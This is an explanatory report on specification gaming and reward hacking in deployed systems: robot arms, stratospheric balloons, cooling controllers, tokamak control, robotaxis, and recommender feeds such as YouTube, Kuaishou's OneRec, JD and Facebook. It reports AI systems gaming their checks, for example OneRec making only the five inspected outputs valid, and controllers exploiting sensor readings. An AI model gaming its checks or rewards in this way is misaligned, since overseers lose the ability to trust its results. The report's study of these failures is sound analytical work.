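Luo and colleagues also found a fix that needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, a program moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to its starting position, re-renders the video and gives it to Robometer. If the robot opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the new video shows both drawers closed, so the attempt receives little reward.

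The repair reduced the average score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes stayed at about 0.6. Policies trained on the repaired reward did about as well as those trained on true completion. In simulation, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9 points. On the real arm, 18.3 percent of trials succeeded and 10.8 percent ended with the wrong drawer open. In the cube arrangement where Robometer had made things worse, the repair eliminated wrong stacks and raised success from 19 to 82 percent.

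Redrawing the frames without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from resetting the objects. Training with a simpler rule, which cancelled the reward whenever another object moved by more than a millimetre, cut the number of successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. The robot had nudged another drawer in 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, so the rule cancelled the reward for nearly all of them.

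The repair depends on a simulator that can put objects back, which a robot learning in a real kitchen doesn't have. It also means the reward doesn't reflect what the robot does to those objects. A robot that knocked over a glass on its way to the drawer could still get the full reward, because the program would stand the glass up again before scoring.

Like the repaired reward, a reward for true completion gave the robot no reason to leave the upper drawer alone. If we also count attempts in which the robot opened both drawers, training on true completion raised the share of attempts that disturbed the upper drawer by 5.0 points, and training on the repaired reward raised it by 4.7, compared with 15.7 for the original Robometer reward.

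## Why are so few cases documented in robots, vehicles and controllers in service?

The robot arm that opened the wrong drawer was in a laboratory, where researchers were looking for that fault. Comparable cases from machines in regular service are very hard to find. The few physical systems whose developers have described both the reward and the safeguards around it help explain why.

### Balloons at the edge of the circle

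Loon, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, provided internet access from balloons in the stratosphere. The balloons could only rise or sink, so they steered by finding a height where the wind blew the right way. Each balloon's usual task was to stay within 50 km of a point on the ground. *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (Bellemare, Candido and colleagues, 2020) describes a controller that chooses whether to rise, sink or stay at the same height. It earns a reward of 1 whenever the balloon is within the 50 km range. According to a reader's notes on the paper (tkukurin, 2020, *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric looney tunes using RL*), the reward shrinks with distance outside that range and includes a term for saving power.

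Loon trained the controller on tens of millions of hours of simulated flight. Candido (2020) writes in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* that engineers then added a safety layer around it. According to the documentation for the Balloon Learning Environment, a simulator that Google released later, such a layer guards against running out of power, flying too low, and too much or too little pressure in the balloon, but the protection is only partial.

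In a 39-day test over the Pacific, the learned controller kept balloons in range more often than Loon's hand-designed one and used less power. Loon then put it into regular service, but the company closed in 2021.

The hand-designed controller headed for the centre of the circle and often overshot. Greaves and Castro (2022) write in *The Balloon Learning Environment* that the learned controller could stay in range longer "by hugging the edge of the area", and they present this as planning ahead.

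*Identifying Optimal Launch Sites of High-Altitude Latex-Balloons using Bayesian Optimisation* (Saunders, Saeedi and colleagues, 2024) describes much the same behaviour and calls it gaming the reward. The agents flew simulated latex balloons and received the same reward everywhere inside the circle. Some learned to fly along the boundary, which is risky because an unexpected wind can push the balloon out. The researchers say the Loon reward is of the same type. When they made the reward increase towards the centre, the balloons spent more time inside the circle, on average, in winds the agents had not trained on.

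The right description depends on what the operator wants. If only time inside the circle matters, a flat reward measures that, and the simulated balloons did badly because their controller failed to generalise to winds that differed from the training winds. But Candido also writes that staying closer to the target gives people there a more stable service, which a flat reward doesn't measure. By that standard, Loon's reward was flawed, and its controller flew in a way consistent with the flaw. The controller still did better than the one it replaced, and none of these accounts describes any harm.

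### A cooling plant with 83 limits

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller that cooled two commercial buildings. Its reward covered only energy use, so switching the plant off would have earned the highest reward. The researchers handled the plant's other requirements by setting 59 limits on the controller's actions and 24 on sensor readings that those actions affect.

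Every five minutes, the controller generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that respect the action limits. Ten neural networks predict each combination's energy use and sensor readings over the next 15 minutes. The controller discards any combination that seems likely to break a limit, leaving a wider margin where the networks disagree. It usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, but in 5 percent of steps it tries a promising one whose predicted results are less certain, in order to learn. The building's own management system runs further safety checks and can change the settings before they reach the equipment.

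The older rule-based controller took over automatically if the learned one went too far past a limit or found no permitted action. The engineers and Trane, the building-controls company, could also switch the learned controller off at any time, and a person had to switch it back on.

The team chose limits partly because they found it very hard to get anyone to say how large the penalty for breaking one should be. Designers of driving rewards have the same trouble choosing a penalty for a crash. Setting the limits was also hard, because the building managers could easily say whether a particular situation was unacceptable but struggled to list every such situation in advance. Some of the limits they agreed on conflicted, so no action could satisfy them all. Others ruled out things the old controller did routinely.

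The engineers noticed those mistakes because the controller stopped or made oddly poor choices. A missing limit would probably be harder to notice, because its main effect might be a lower energy bill.

It can be hard to tell whether a controller is exploiting a flaw in its specification or doing its job well. One cooling controller had to keep the water supply at or below 45°F, as measured by a main sensor. A sensor inside one of the chillers read 2 degrees higher than the main one, so setting that chiller to 45 produced water that the main sensor measured at 43. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47, which brought the main reading to exactly 45.

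Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it is one if the chiller's sensor was wrong. If the main sensor had been reading 2 degrees too low, the same behaviour would have sent out water that was too warm while the main reading stayed within its limit. Training would favour the behaviour in both cases because the reward and limits depend on the readings.

### Plasma in an experimental reactor

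In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained policies in a simulator and ran them unchanged on a research reactor in Lausanne. Each policy sets the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. The reward compares quantities such as the plasma's current, position and shape with their targets and gives each a score between 0 and 1. It then combines the scores in a way that favours improving the worst one, for example with a geometric mean.

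A geometric mean penalizes sacrificing one target for another. If two targets each score 0.5, their ordinary average and geometric mean are both 0.5. If one rises to 0.9 while the other falls to 0.1, the average stays at 0.5 but the geometric mean drops to 0.3. This protects only the targets included in the reward, and many of the driving rewards lack even that protection because they simply add their terms.

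The simulation ends with a large penalty if the policy exceeds an operating limit, such as the maximum current in a coil. The team used the same method to keep the policy out of conditions that the simulator models badly. This defends directly against simulator exploits, as long as the engineers know where the simulator is wrong.

On the real machine, a conventional controller creates the plasma and then hands over to the learned policy. Degrave and colleagues say that their training can't guarantee that the policy avoids a disruption, a sudden loss of control of the plasma. They advise adding a simpler fallback controller or an automatic cut-out on any reactor that couldn't tolerate a disruption.

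When the team trained a policy to maintain only the plasma's position and current, it also made the plasma less elongated, which nobody had requested. Reducing the elongation removes an instability and makes the plasma easier to control, but elongated plasmas keep their heat better. An experimenter who wanted a hot plasma but didn't specify it would therefore have run into the omitted-attribute problem on a real machine.

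The coil strain that the reactor's physicists objected to is a clearer case of unwanted behaviour. Degrave and colleagues list among their interesting findings that their policies freely combine two sets of coils that conventional designs usually keep separate. They present this as a capability and don't mention mechanical strain in the list. The physicists' objection appears in the collection by Dharna and colleagues, who say that researchers seldom document such behaviour formally and mostly pass it on as anecdotes.

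### A walking robot on sale

Spot, the inspection robot from Boston Dynamics, is the only one of these four systems that customers can buy. The company names its reward terms but not their weights, so nobody outside the company can calculate, for example, how many falls faster walking would offset in the total reward.

The failures the company describes are falls, which lose reward, so they aren't cases of a robot gaming its reward. A more likely example of gaming would be a robot that follows commands without falling but has an ugly or wasteful gait, and an operator might never report that as a fault.

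### What reinforcement learning does in driving software

Developers of driving software mostly describe RL as a later stage of training. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a driving model, first learns from recorded examples. RL then rewards it for the quality of its written reasoning and for driving in line with that reasoning. A larger model grades the reasoning, so the reward could have the same kind of blind spots as the reward models for robot arms.

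The robotaxi company Waymo outlined its system in December 2025. Its driving model learns from recorded driving and from simulation, where it receives rewards and penalties. A separate software layer on the car checks the paths the model proposes.

Starting from imitation keeps a policy close to ordinary human driving, at least if later training is limited. The separate check can block a dangerous path even if that path earned a high reward in training. But it can block only what its designers defined as dangerous, so it would probably not stop a car from waiting too long at junctions. Neither description is detailed enough to show how much of a car's behaviour on the road comes from RL.

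### Two public incidents

In March 2018, a test car driven by Uber's software killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, published a detailed report on the crash in 2019.

The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her by turns as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the label changed it discarded her previous movements, so it failed to predict her path. It wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When it detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it delayed braking for one second. Engineers had added that delay so that the car wouldn't brake violently for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo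 had built into the car. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone.

The harm in this case is certain, but the NTSB's account describes faulty perception, a missing rule and a delay set by hand. Nothing in it suggests that a learned policy exploited a reward. The delay resembles a badly weighted reward because it traded safety for a smoother ride, but people chose that trade-off themselves.

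The second incident is harder to classify. In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 robotaxis because they could drive past stopped school buses, which is illegal when a bus has its red lights flashing. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported about 20 such cases. Waymo's filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, describes the behaviour and a software update to correct it.

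The public record is not enough to show whether this was specification gaming. The cars may have failed to recognise the flashing lights, or a hand-written rule may have let them move off too early. They may also have followed a learned policy that had earned more reward by going than by waiting, as the cars that ran stop signs in the Tartu simulator did. Telling these apart would require Waymo to release what the car perceived in each case and how its training reward scored passing the bus compared with waiting.

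### Four explanations for the thin record

Engineers may catch most exploits before release, as they did with the coil strain. The cooling team built a few dozen tests of whether its networks had learned sensible relationships, such as the extra energy it takes to run too many chillers. The team found that early versions ignored the settings they were supposed to choose. But checks like these work best on behaviour that someone recognises as wrong. Loon's controller went into service flying near the edge of the circle because the engineers had no reason to object to it staying in range longer.

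Simulator exploits also fail on hardware, so some cases must never appear in service. This can't be the whole explanation, because most cases on Krakovna's list don't depend on a faulty simulator, and the wrong-drawer behaviour carried over to a real arm. The cooling controller learned from the plants themselves, so it had no simulator to exploit.

A simpler explanation is that few machines in service have learned from rewards. Rawat counts the cooling work as two field experiments rather than a broad or lasting rollout. Loon has closed, and the Lausanne reactor is a research machine. RL also competes with other control methods. *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a controller that plans with a physical model of the balloon. In simulation, it kept balloons in range 24 percent longer than Loon's learned controller, or about 1.8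 more hours a day.

The last explanation is secrecy, since companies don't have to publish their rewards. An outsider who sees a robot behave oddly can't tell whether the behaviour earned reward, and even the operator may not know. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) says that its controllers don't calculate the reward when running on the reactor. If other developers work the same way, their logs will contain the behaviour but not the reward it would have earned.

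When few physical products use RL and some failures stay secret, there may be no public cases even if failures occur. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 such products are in service, that each has a 10 percent chance of gaming its reward, and that half of these cases become public. Each product then has a 5 percent chance of producing a public case, and the chance of seeing none is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. With 200 products, the chance of seeing none would be below one in 20,000. An empty record is therefore very weak evidence of safety while such products are rare, but it would become real evidence if they became common and reporting stayed as good.

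The small number of systems probably explains most of the gap for industrial controllers. It explains less for walking robots, where RL is now the main learning method, and there testing before release seems the more likely reason. For cars, secrecy makes it impossible to judge. Different records would support each explanation:

| Explanation | What we should find if it is the main reason |
|---|---|
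| Engineers catch exploits before release | Many exploits in companies' test records, few in their service records |
| Simulator exploits fail on hardware | Most exploits from training earn no reward in the first hardware trials |
| Few machines in service use RL | A short list of such products, with a normal rate of exploits among them |
| Companies don't disclose cases | Exploits in service records that never appeared in public |

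Companies could produce some of this evidence without new experiments. They could calculate the reward a machine would have earned from its logs in service, then look at the episodes where a high reward coincided with a complaint, a repair or a human taking over. This would be easy for the cooling plant, because its reward is a reading from an energy meter, but a reward based on exact positions in a simulator would be hard to reconstruct from real sensors.

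## What do recommender systems optimise, and how much of it is reinforcement learning?

Companies that run recommender systems have published more about their rewards than makers of cars and robots have, and a few report specification gaming in their own systems. Much of a feed's optimisation involves no RL, so readers who don't know how a feed works can easily misread those reports.

### How a feed gets its order

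When someone opens a video app, it has to pick a handful of videos from a very large stock. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, handles more than 400,000 requests a second and has under half a second for each, according to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). An accurate model could not score a billion videos in that time, so most systems narrow the choice in stages. *OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence, in which a retrieval stage picks candidates with little computation, a pre-ranking stage discards many of them, and a ranking stage orders the rest. The ranking stage can't recover a good video that retrieval missed.

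To rank the candidates, models predict how likely this person is to click on each one, watch it for a long time, like it or comment on it. A formula then multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. The following example uses invented numbers and always counts a like as 1 point.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment counts for 2 | Score if a comment counts for 5 |
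|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photos | 10% | 1% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Political argument | 4% | 3% | 0.10 | 0.19 |

Raising the weight on comments puts the argument first instead of the photos, even though the posts, the person and the predictions stay the same. The order flips when a comment counts for 3.

Companies choose between versions of a feed with A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users get different versions. Kuaishou tested its new recommender for a week on 5 percent of traffic, or about 20 million of its 400 million daily users if traffic is spread evenly. The company treats a 0.1 percent difference in time spent in the app as statistically significant.

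### The model, the policy and the company

Up to three processes can optimise the same feed. The most common is supervised learning, which trains the prediction models on records of what people did. Training rewards these models for accuracy, so a model that predicts a 3 percent chance of a comment gets no reward if the person comments. The formula then picks whatever scores highest now, without accounting for what the person does afterwards.

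An RL policy can take later behaviour into account. Suppose a prank clip scores 0.9 and its viewers go on to produce another 2 points in the session, on average, while the first episode of a cooking series scores 0.7 and its viewers go on to produce another 3. A system that ranks by the next click alone shows the prank clip. An RL policy that maximises the session total shows the cooking episode, because 3.7 is more than 2.9. It would make the same choice if the later points came from people who felt unable to stop scrolling.

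The company also optimises, because it keeps whichever version raises its metrics. Suppose engineers build 20 supervised rankers with different weights, test each for a week and keep the one whose users come back on the most days. The company has then selected a ranker for its effect on later behaviour, even though no model in it predicts whether anyone will come back. A version that brought people back by making them anxious about missing something could win as easily as one that showed them better videos. If the company repeats this every month, the effects can build up without any RL.

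*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes YouTube's recommender as this kind of two-level problem. At the lower level, a model trains on a proxy reward. At the upper level, engineers look for the combination of model and reward that does best on the company's main metrics with real users.

Selection by A/B test is a much weaker search than RL. It can choose only among versions that someone has built, while RL adjusts a policy's parameters directly. It also responds only to effects that appear during the test, so a feed that slowly wore people out over a year could win every one-week test. A company therefore can't answer concerns about long-term effects just by saying that its ranker uses no RL.

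### Reinforcement learning at YouTube

The RL component that proposes candidate videos at YouTube comes from a 2019 paper by Minmin Chen and colleagues. It uses an algorithm called REINFORCE, which makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. The basic algorithm assumes that the policy in training chose those actions itself. A recommender usually has to learn from logs of what an older policy showed, so engineers correct for the difference. As *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) explains, they multiply each logged example by

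(probability of the action under the new policy) / (probability under the old policy)

Rawat describes a simulation that shows the effect of the correction. There are ten items worth 1 to 10 points, and the old policy shows the worst ones most often, from 10 times in 55 for the 1-point item down to once in 55 for the 10-point item. Without the correction, the learner comes to show each item in proportion to its value times how often it appears in the logs. The items worth 5 and 6 points then get about 14 percent of the recommendations each, while the best item gets under 5 percent, the same as the worst. With the correction, the learner finds the best item. The reward was right in both cases, so the uncorrected learner's failure isn't a reward-specification failure.

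That correction puts nearly all the probability on a single item, which is a drawback for a feed that shows several items at once. In a second simulation, a version adapted for two slots divided its choices roughly 60 to 40 between items worth 10 and 9 points. YouTube introduced these changes one at a time and tested each against the previous version, so Rawat warns against adding up the gains.

A second YouTube project, SlateQ, tried to estimate the long-term value of a whole page of recommendations. There are more than 10²⁰ ways to choose 10 videos from 500 candidates, far too many to evaluate separately. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) sets out the assumptions that make the problem manageable: the user picks one item from the page, and only that item affects the reward and what the user does next. The value of a page is then

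Q(page) = Σ P(user picks item i from the page) × Q(item i)

These assumptions leave out some effects. For example, if a headline upsets someone who scrolls past it, SlateQ does not count any long-term harm from that headline. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) reports a live experiment on YouTube's homepage with a cautious form of the method. The method estimated how people would behave later if the existing recommender stayed unchanged, then used those estimates to improve the recommender by one step.

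By 2026, YouTube also used RL to order the videos on its watch page, the page where a video plays. Wang and colleagues describe a ranking model that estimates the long-term value of each ordering, using a reward based on what people do during a session.

### How common it is elsewhere

YouTube's use of RL is probably not typical. In *RecoMind*, a paper from Pinterest, Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025) write that large recommenders commonly use supervised learning and that deployment of RL at this scale "remains scarce". They say this is because a policy has to explore hundreds of millions of items and because rebuilding a working system around RL is costly and risky.

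Their own method trains an RL policy on simulated users. The company's existing prediction model supplies both the users' reactions and the reward, which is a weighted sum of its predictions, like the score in the table of posts. A policy trained this way could learn to favour items that the model overrates. But in a live test on a video platform, the number of videos that people watched for more than 10 seconds rose by 15.81 percent, so if the policy did exploit errors in the simulation, this didn't cancel out the real gain.

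Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GenRec*, tested a new recommender on the homepage of the shopping company JD for a month. With supervised training alone, it raised clicks by 8.5 percent and transactions by 7.3 percent compared with the existing system. Adding RL increased those gains to 9.5 and 8.7 percent, so most of the improvement came without it. JD has since put the RL version into full use.

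### OneRec

Kuaishou's OneRec replaces the stages of the usual pipeline with one model that generates an identifier for a video, much as a language model generates a word. It serves the feeds of Kuaishou and Kuaishou Lite, which together have 400 million daily users, and handled about a quarter of their requests in 2025. Kuaishou judges its success mainly by the total time people spend in the app and by a measure of retention over seven days.

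Kuaishou's OneRec first learns to imitate what the old recommender showed people, and then trains with reinforcement learning. For this, the model generates 512 videos for each of a random 1 percent of users, and a reward model scores them. The reward model learns from records of clicks, likes, viewing and other behaviour. Kuaishou needs it because, as Deng and colleagues point out, a person usually sees only one set of results per request, so nobody knows how they would have reacted to the others.

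This reward scores each video separately. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) acknowledges that the system relies on rules linking short-term and long-term returns, and that the model doesn't optimise long-term value directly. OneRec therefore uses RL algorithms but doesn't plan for a user's later behaviour, which is the most worrying use of RL in a feed. The pressure towards retention comes mostly from the engineers, who choose between versions partly by how well they retain users.

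RL is also not the only way to push a feed towards a high reward. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Kuaishou has deployed to favour "business value", such as clicks, gifts and conversions. The method leaves the recommender's training unchanged and multiplies the probability of each option by exp(score/β) as the model generates its recommendations. The same formula predicted how often a robot arm would open the wrong drawer. If the reward model overrates an option, the feed will show it more often, even without RL.

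### Gaming during OneRec's development

The first OneRec report describes a small but clear case of specification gaming. After RL began, more than half of the identifiers the model generated matched no real video. The engineers added a reward for valid identifiers, but for each request they checked only five of the model's 128 suggestions, the ones it rated most probable. Those five soon became valid every time, while the share of valid identifiers among all 128 rose and then fell. The model had learned to produce valid output only where the engineers checked. When they checked five at random instead, the share among all 128 reached 95 percent.

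Without extra filtering, OneRec showed people many more clips from content farms, accounts that mostly recut and repost existing videos. Kuaishou thought this might damage its community of creators, so engineers reduced the reward for such clips once their share passed a set limit. Exposure to them fell by 9.59 percent, while watch time and app stay time held steady. By the company's objective, the original reward had the flaw that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model describes, because it omitted something the company valued. The OneRec report doesn't show that the clips had harmed anyone.

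A third result comes from a series of experiments in which the only reward was the predicted chance that a person would view the video. One experiment compared training on recommendations from a fixed earlier model with training on recommendations from the current policy. Using the current policy raised the predicted chance of viewing by 5.6 percent, but app stay time by only 0.04 percent. The engineers called this "slight reward hacking" and blamed a poor definition of the reward.

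Adding RL had originally worked much better. In one comparison, it raised the same prediction by 6.6 percent and app stay time by 0.38 percent. A similar gain in reward later came with only a 0.04 percent increase in stay time, which is too small to tell from zero by Kuaishou's own standard. We would expect this result if the policy had started to exploit errors in the prediction, but also if people had little more time to give the app. Kuaishou could settle this by comparing predicted viewing with actual viewing for the videos each policy chose.

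### More likes or more time

The V2 report states that "the reward model is susceptible to reward hacking" and describes a second kind of reward based on what people did. Each video is scored by ranking how long a person watched it against how long they watched other videos of similar length, so long videos don't score well just because they are long. If someone watches 40 seconds of a one-minute video, and that is longer than they watched 80 percent of comparable videos, the score is about 0.8. The top quarter of videos in each batch count as +1, videos that people marked as disliked count as −1, and the rest count as 0.

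Kuaishou then tested the two rewards against each other in live feeds. All the figures are changes relative to the first version of OneRec.

| Measure | Main app, reward model | Main app, user feedback | Lite app, reward model | Lite app, user feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App stay time | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.163% | +0.213% |
| Watch time | +0.537% | +0.610% | +0.503% | +0.172% |
| Likes | +6.55% | +2.44% | +7.80% | +4.01% |
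| Comments | +15.47% | +0.94% | +11.28% | +3.96% |

The figures don't support the conclusion that the policy trained on the reward model gamed it by collecting likes and comments instead of holding people's attention. The likes and comments came from real people, whereas a policy that exploited errors in the reward model would raise predicted likes without raising real ones. App stay time also rose under both rewards. The two increases differ by 0.03 percentage points on the main app and 0.05 on the Lite app, less than the 0.1 percent that Kuaishou treats as significant. On the Lite app, the reward model produced the larger gain in watch time.

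The engineers' explanation is more convincing. Their reward model combines many goals, including likes and comments, while the feedback reward depends mostly on viewing time. Each policy did relatively well on what its reward measured, so the difference is a trade-off between goals. The test would be evidence of a reward-specification failure only if Kuaishou considered the extra likes and comments worthless or harmful. Kuaishou calls app stay time its most important metric and uses the other metrics to gauge people's experience. Both versions also used V2's new architecture, so their improvement over the first OneRec doesn't come from the rewards alone.

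The V2 developers also claim that rewards based on real feedback avoid reward hacking. These rewards do avoid errors in a reward model's predictions. But if what matters is whether people are glad they watched, viewing time is still a proxy, and a recommender can increase it in ways that people would later regret.

A separate test gives stronger evidence that V2 did worse on an outcome its feedback reward doesn't measure. When V2 handled every request for 1 percent of traffic, likes rose by 15 percent on the main app. But views of "cold-start" videos, which are new and have little or no viewing history, fell by 44.7 percent there and by 36.7 percent on the Lite app. The drop hurts people who post new videos, and the engineers call it a critical challenge. The test changed the architecture as well as the reward, so it can't show which caused the drop.

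### A shopping feed without its gate

Zou and colleagues at JD also report reward hacking. Their reward model sometimes gave decent scores to real products unrelated to what the shopper wanted. They added a "relevance gate" that sets the reward for such products to zero, then tested what happened without it.

Before RL, the product the shopper had chosen was among the model's 50 suggestions in 71.9 percent of cases. After RL without the gate, this fell to 69.8 percent, while the best reward-model score among the suggestions rose slightly, from 0.178 to 0.180. Zou and colleagues call this "a clear sign of reward hacking".

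The ungated reward was probably flawed, but these results are only weak evidence that the policy exploited it. With the gate in place, the same training method reached a score of 0.186 and a hit rate of 72.5 percent. A policy that games a reward normally earns more of it than one that behaves well, but here the policy suspected of gaming earned less. The hit rate is also an imperfect measure because it comes from old records of what shoppers chose, so a good suggestion that the shopper never saw would count as a miss. The test used stored data, so no shopper was affected.

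### Language models that redesign the reward

At YouTube, language models now help write rewards. Wang and colleagues built a system of agents, based on Google's Gemini models, that propose changes to a recommender, train the new versions and test them on live traffic. When language models write rewards for simulated robots, the simulator can show immediately whether a robot has succeeded, but Wang and colleagues point out that recommenders have no such "clear oracle" for user satisfaction. The evidence is indirect and noisy, and it takes days or weeks to arrive.

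One agent searches user logs for patterns, such as whether people watch shared videos for longer, and turns them into new reward formulas. It can't compare formulas by how accurately a model learns to predict each one, because some, such as clicks alone, are easier to predict than others, such as a mixture of clicks and satisfaction. So it uses another proxy, such as how well the model's scores match which videos people watched for a long time. A second agent chooses candidates for live tests and follows limits that engineers set on certain metrics. Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the results at the end.

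In one launch, an agent multiplied the existing reward by a new factor for whether the user was actively engaging with the site. A YouTube-wide metric rose by 0.05 percent and a metric for the page by 0.17 percent, both statistically significant. In another launch, the system adjusted four settings of the reward in two weeks, after engineers had tried for months without finding values that improved both metrics. It used no offline measure for this, so the company designed the reward entirely by choosing among versions in live tests.

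Wang and colleagues present these changes as better aligned with long-term satisfaction. But they label the two metrics only "YouTube-level" and "surface-level", so a reader can't tell whether people became more satisfied or just used YouTube more.

The agents also make selection much faster, running roughly 100 experiments a week, while engineers run about one to ten. If 100 changes with no real effect went through live tests at the usual 95 percent confidence level, two or three would look like significant improvements by chance. Repeating the tests would expose most of these false positives, but not a reward that reliably raises the company's metrics at its users' expense. A faster search is more likely to find such a reward.

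## Was engagement a mistaken objective or the one the companies wanted?

A company can reward something that harms its users by mistake, or because the thing it rewards is what it wants. People who say that feeds already game their rewards usually cite YouTube's switch to watch time in 2012 and Facebook's switch to "meaningful social interactions" in 2018. In either case, if the metric rose and the company itself judged the result to be bad and then changed the objective, the objective failed by the company's own standard, and there is no need to guess what the company wanted.

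### YouTube's clicks

YouTube once recommended videos largely by how likely people were to click on them. In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering there, gives the example of a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights. The fan clicks on a video whose title and thumbnail suggest it has them, but it shows someone in a bedroom talking about the match. The next recommendation is much the same. Measured by clicks, each of these recommendations is a success, even though the fan never finds the highlights.

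In 2012 YouTube began to rank videos by watch time. Goodrow writes that views immediately fell by 20 percent and that the company kept the change anyway. The Google engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin give a similar reason for the change in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016), writing that ranking by click rate often promoted deceptive videos that people didn't finish. For clicks, then, the answer to all three questions is yes. The fall in views also roughly indicates how far the old ranking had inflated them.

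The boat-race agent found the lagoon by itself, whereas on YouTube uploaders made the misleading thumbnails and the ranking system spread the ones that attracted clicks. Freezing the system would not have stopped this, because the uploaders would have kept experimenting. The 2012 change also came years before YouTube described using RL to propose videos, so it is evidence of a flawed ranking objective rather than a flawed RL reward.

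### A billion hours a day

Watch time was also a proxy for viewers' happiness. In *Measure What Matters* (2018), John Doerr's book on business goals, Goodrow recalls arguing for it with two imaginary videos about tying a bow tie. One teaches the knot in a minute, while the other is ten minutes long, full of jokes, and may or may not leave the viewer able to tie one. Goodrow thought YouTube should prefer the longer video because people who choose to keep watching must be happier with what they see. Longer viewing would also bring in more advertising, which would attract more people to make videos.

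YouTube set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, about ten times the 2012 level, and reached it that October.

By 2021 Goodrow was writing that not all watch time is equal and that YouTube didn't want people to regret the time they spent. The company had started surveying viewers, asking them to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most people don't fill in a survey for every video, so a model predicts the missing ratings. In January 2019 YouTube had also said it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, such as those promoting fake cures or claiming the earth is flat.

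The answers for watch time are therefore less clear. Watch time rose, and the company decided that some of the extra hours were bad, but it kept the metric and added new measures alongside it. The predicted ratings are another proxy and can also be wrong. People who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't.

One episode suggests that watch time was sometimes a poor guide even to YouTube's commercial interests. Goodrow says in Doerr's book that when YouTube stopped recommending trashy, tabloid-style videos, watch time fell by half a percent but later rose above its previous level. A team that judged the change by its first few weeks would have reversed it and ended up with less viewing.

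### Facebook's points for comments

Facebook announced its change in January 2018. Adam Mosseri, who then ran its News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed would favour posts that started conversations. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but find that time more valuable.

Engineers turned this aim into a points system. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) give the weights in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a *Wall Street Journal* report based on internal documents:

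| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or a share with no added text | 5 |
| Comment, message or share that Facebook classed as significant | 30 |

The points also depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Leaving that aside, a post with ten likes, ten angry faces and one long comment would score 90, while a post with 80 likes would score 80. The weights did not distinguish congratulatory comments from insulting ones.

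Facebook's own researchers warned in an internal memo of "unhealthy side effects" on political posts and news, according to Hagey and Horwitz. One Polish party's social media team told the company that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80 percent because of the new ranking. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the newspaper that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had a team to track down those cases.

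*Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'*, a *Washington Post* report by Merrill and Oremus (2021), traces how Facebook changed the weight it gave emoji reactions. In 2017 Facebook began giving them five times the weight of a like, and an employee warned early on that this might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook lowered the weight in steps and set it to zero for angry reactions in September 2020. Its data scientists then found that people saw less misinformation and were just as active as before.

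The larger weights were harder to change. Facebook stopped using predictions that a post would spread through long chains of shares as a reason to boost posts about health and politics. When staff proposed extending this to other subjects in 2020, Zuckerberg wouldn't accept it if it meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions, according to an internal memo. In August 2021 the company announced that it would give less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts.

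| Objective | Did the metric rise? | Did the company judge the result bad? | Did it change the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube: clicks | Yes | Yes | Yes, in 2012 |
| YouTube: watch time | Yes, about tenfold in four years | Partly | It added other measures |
| Facebook: points for angry faces | Perhaps not, since removing them didn't reduce activity | Yes | Yes, by 2020 |
| Facebook: points for comments and shares | Unclear | Its researchers did, its executives partly | Mainly for politics and health |

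Clicks are the only signal with a clear yes in every column. The points for angry faces were a plain mistake, because the company itself acknowledged that they did harm, and they brought it no measurable benefit. The points for comments and shares are the most disputed case and the one critics cite most often. Published accounts of these points concentrate on side effects and contain little about how much the points raised the metric.

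### A good objective for the company and a bad one for others

On the rival reading of these cases, feeds did what the business wanted but harmed other people, much as a factory can succeed at making steel while polluting a river. On this reading, the fault lies in whose objective counted, not in how engineers wrote it down.

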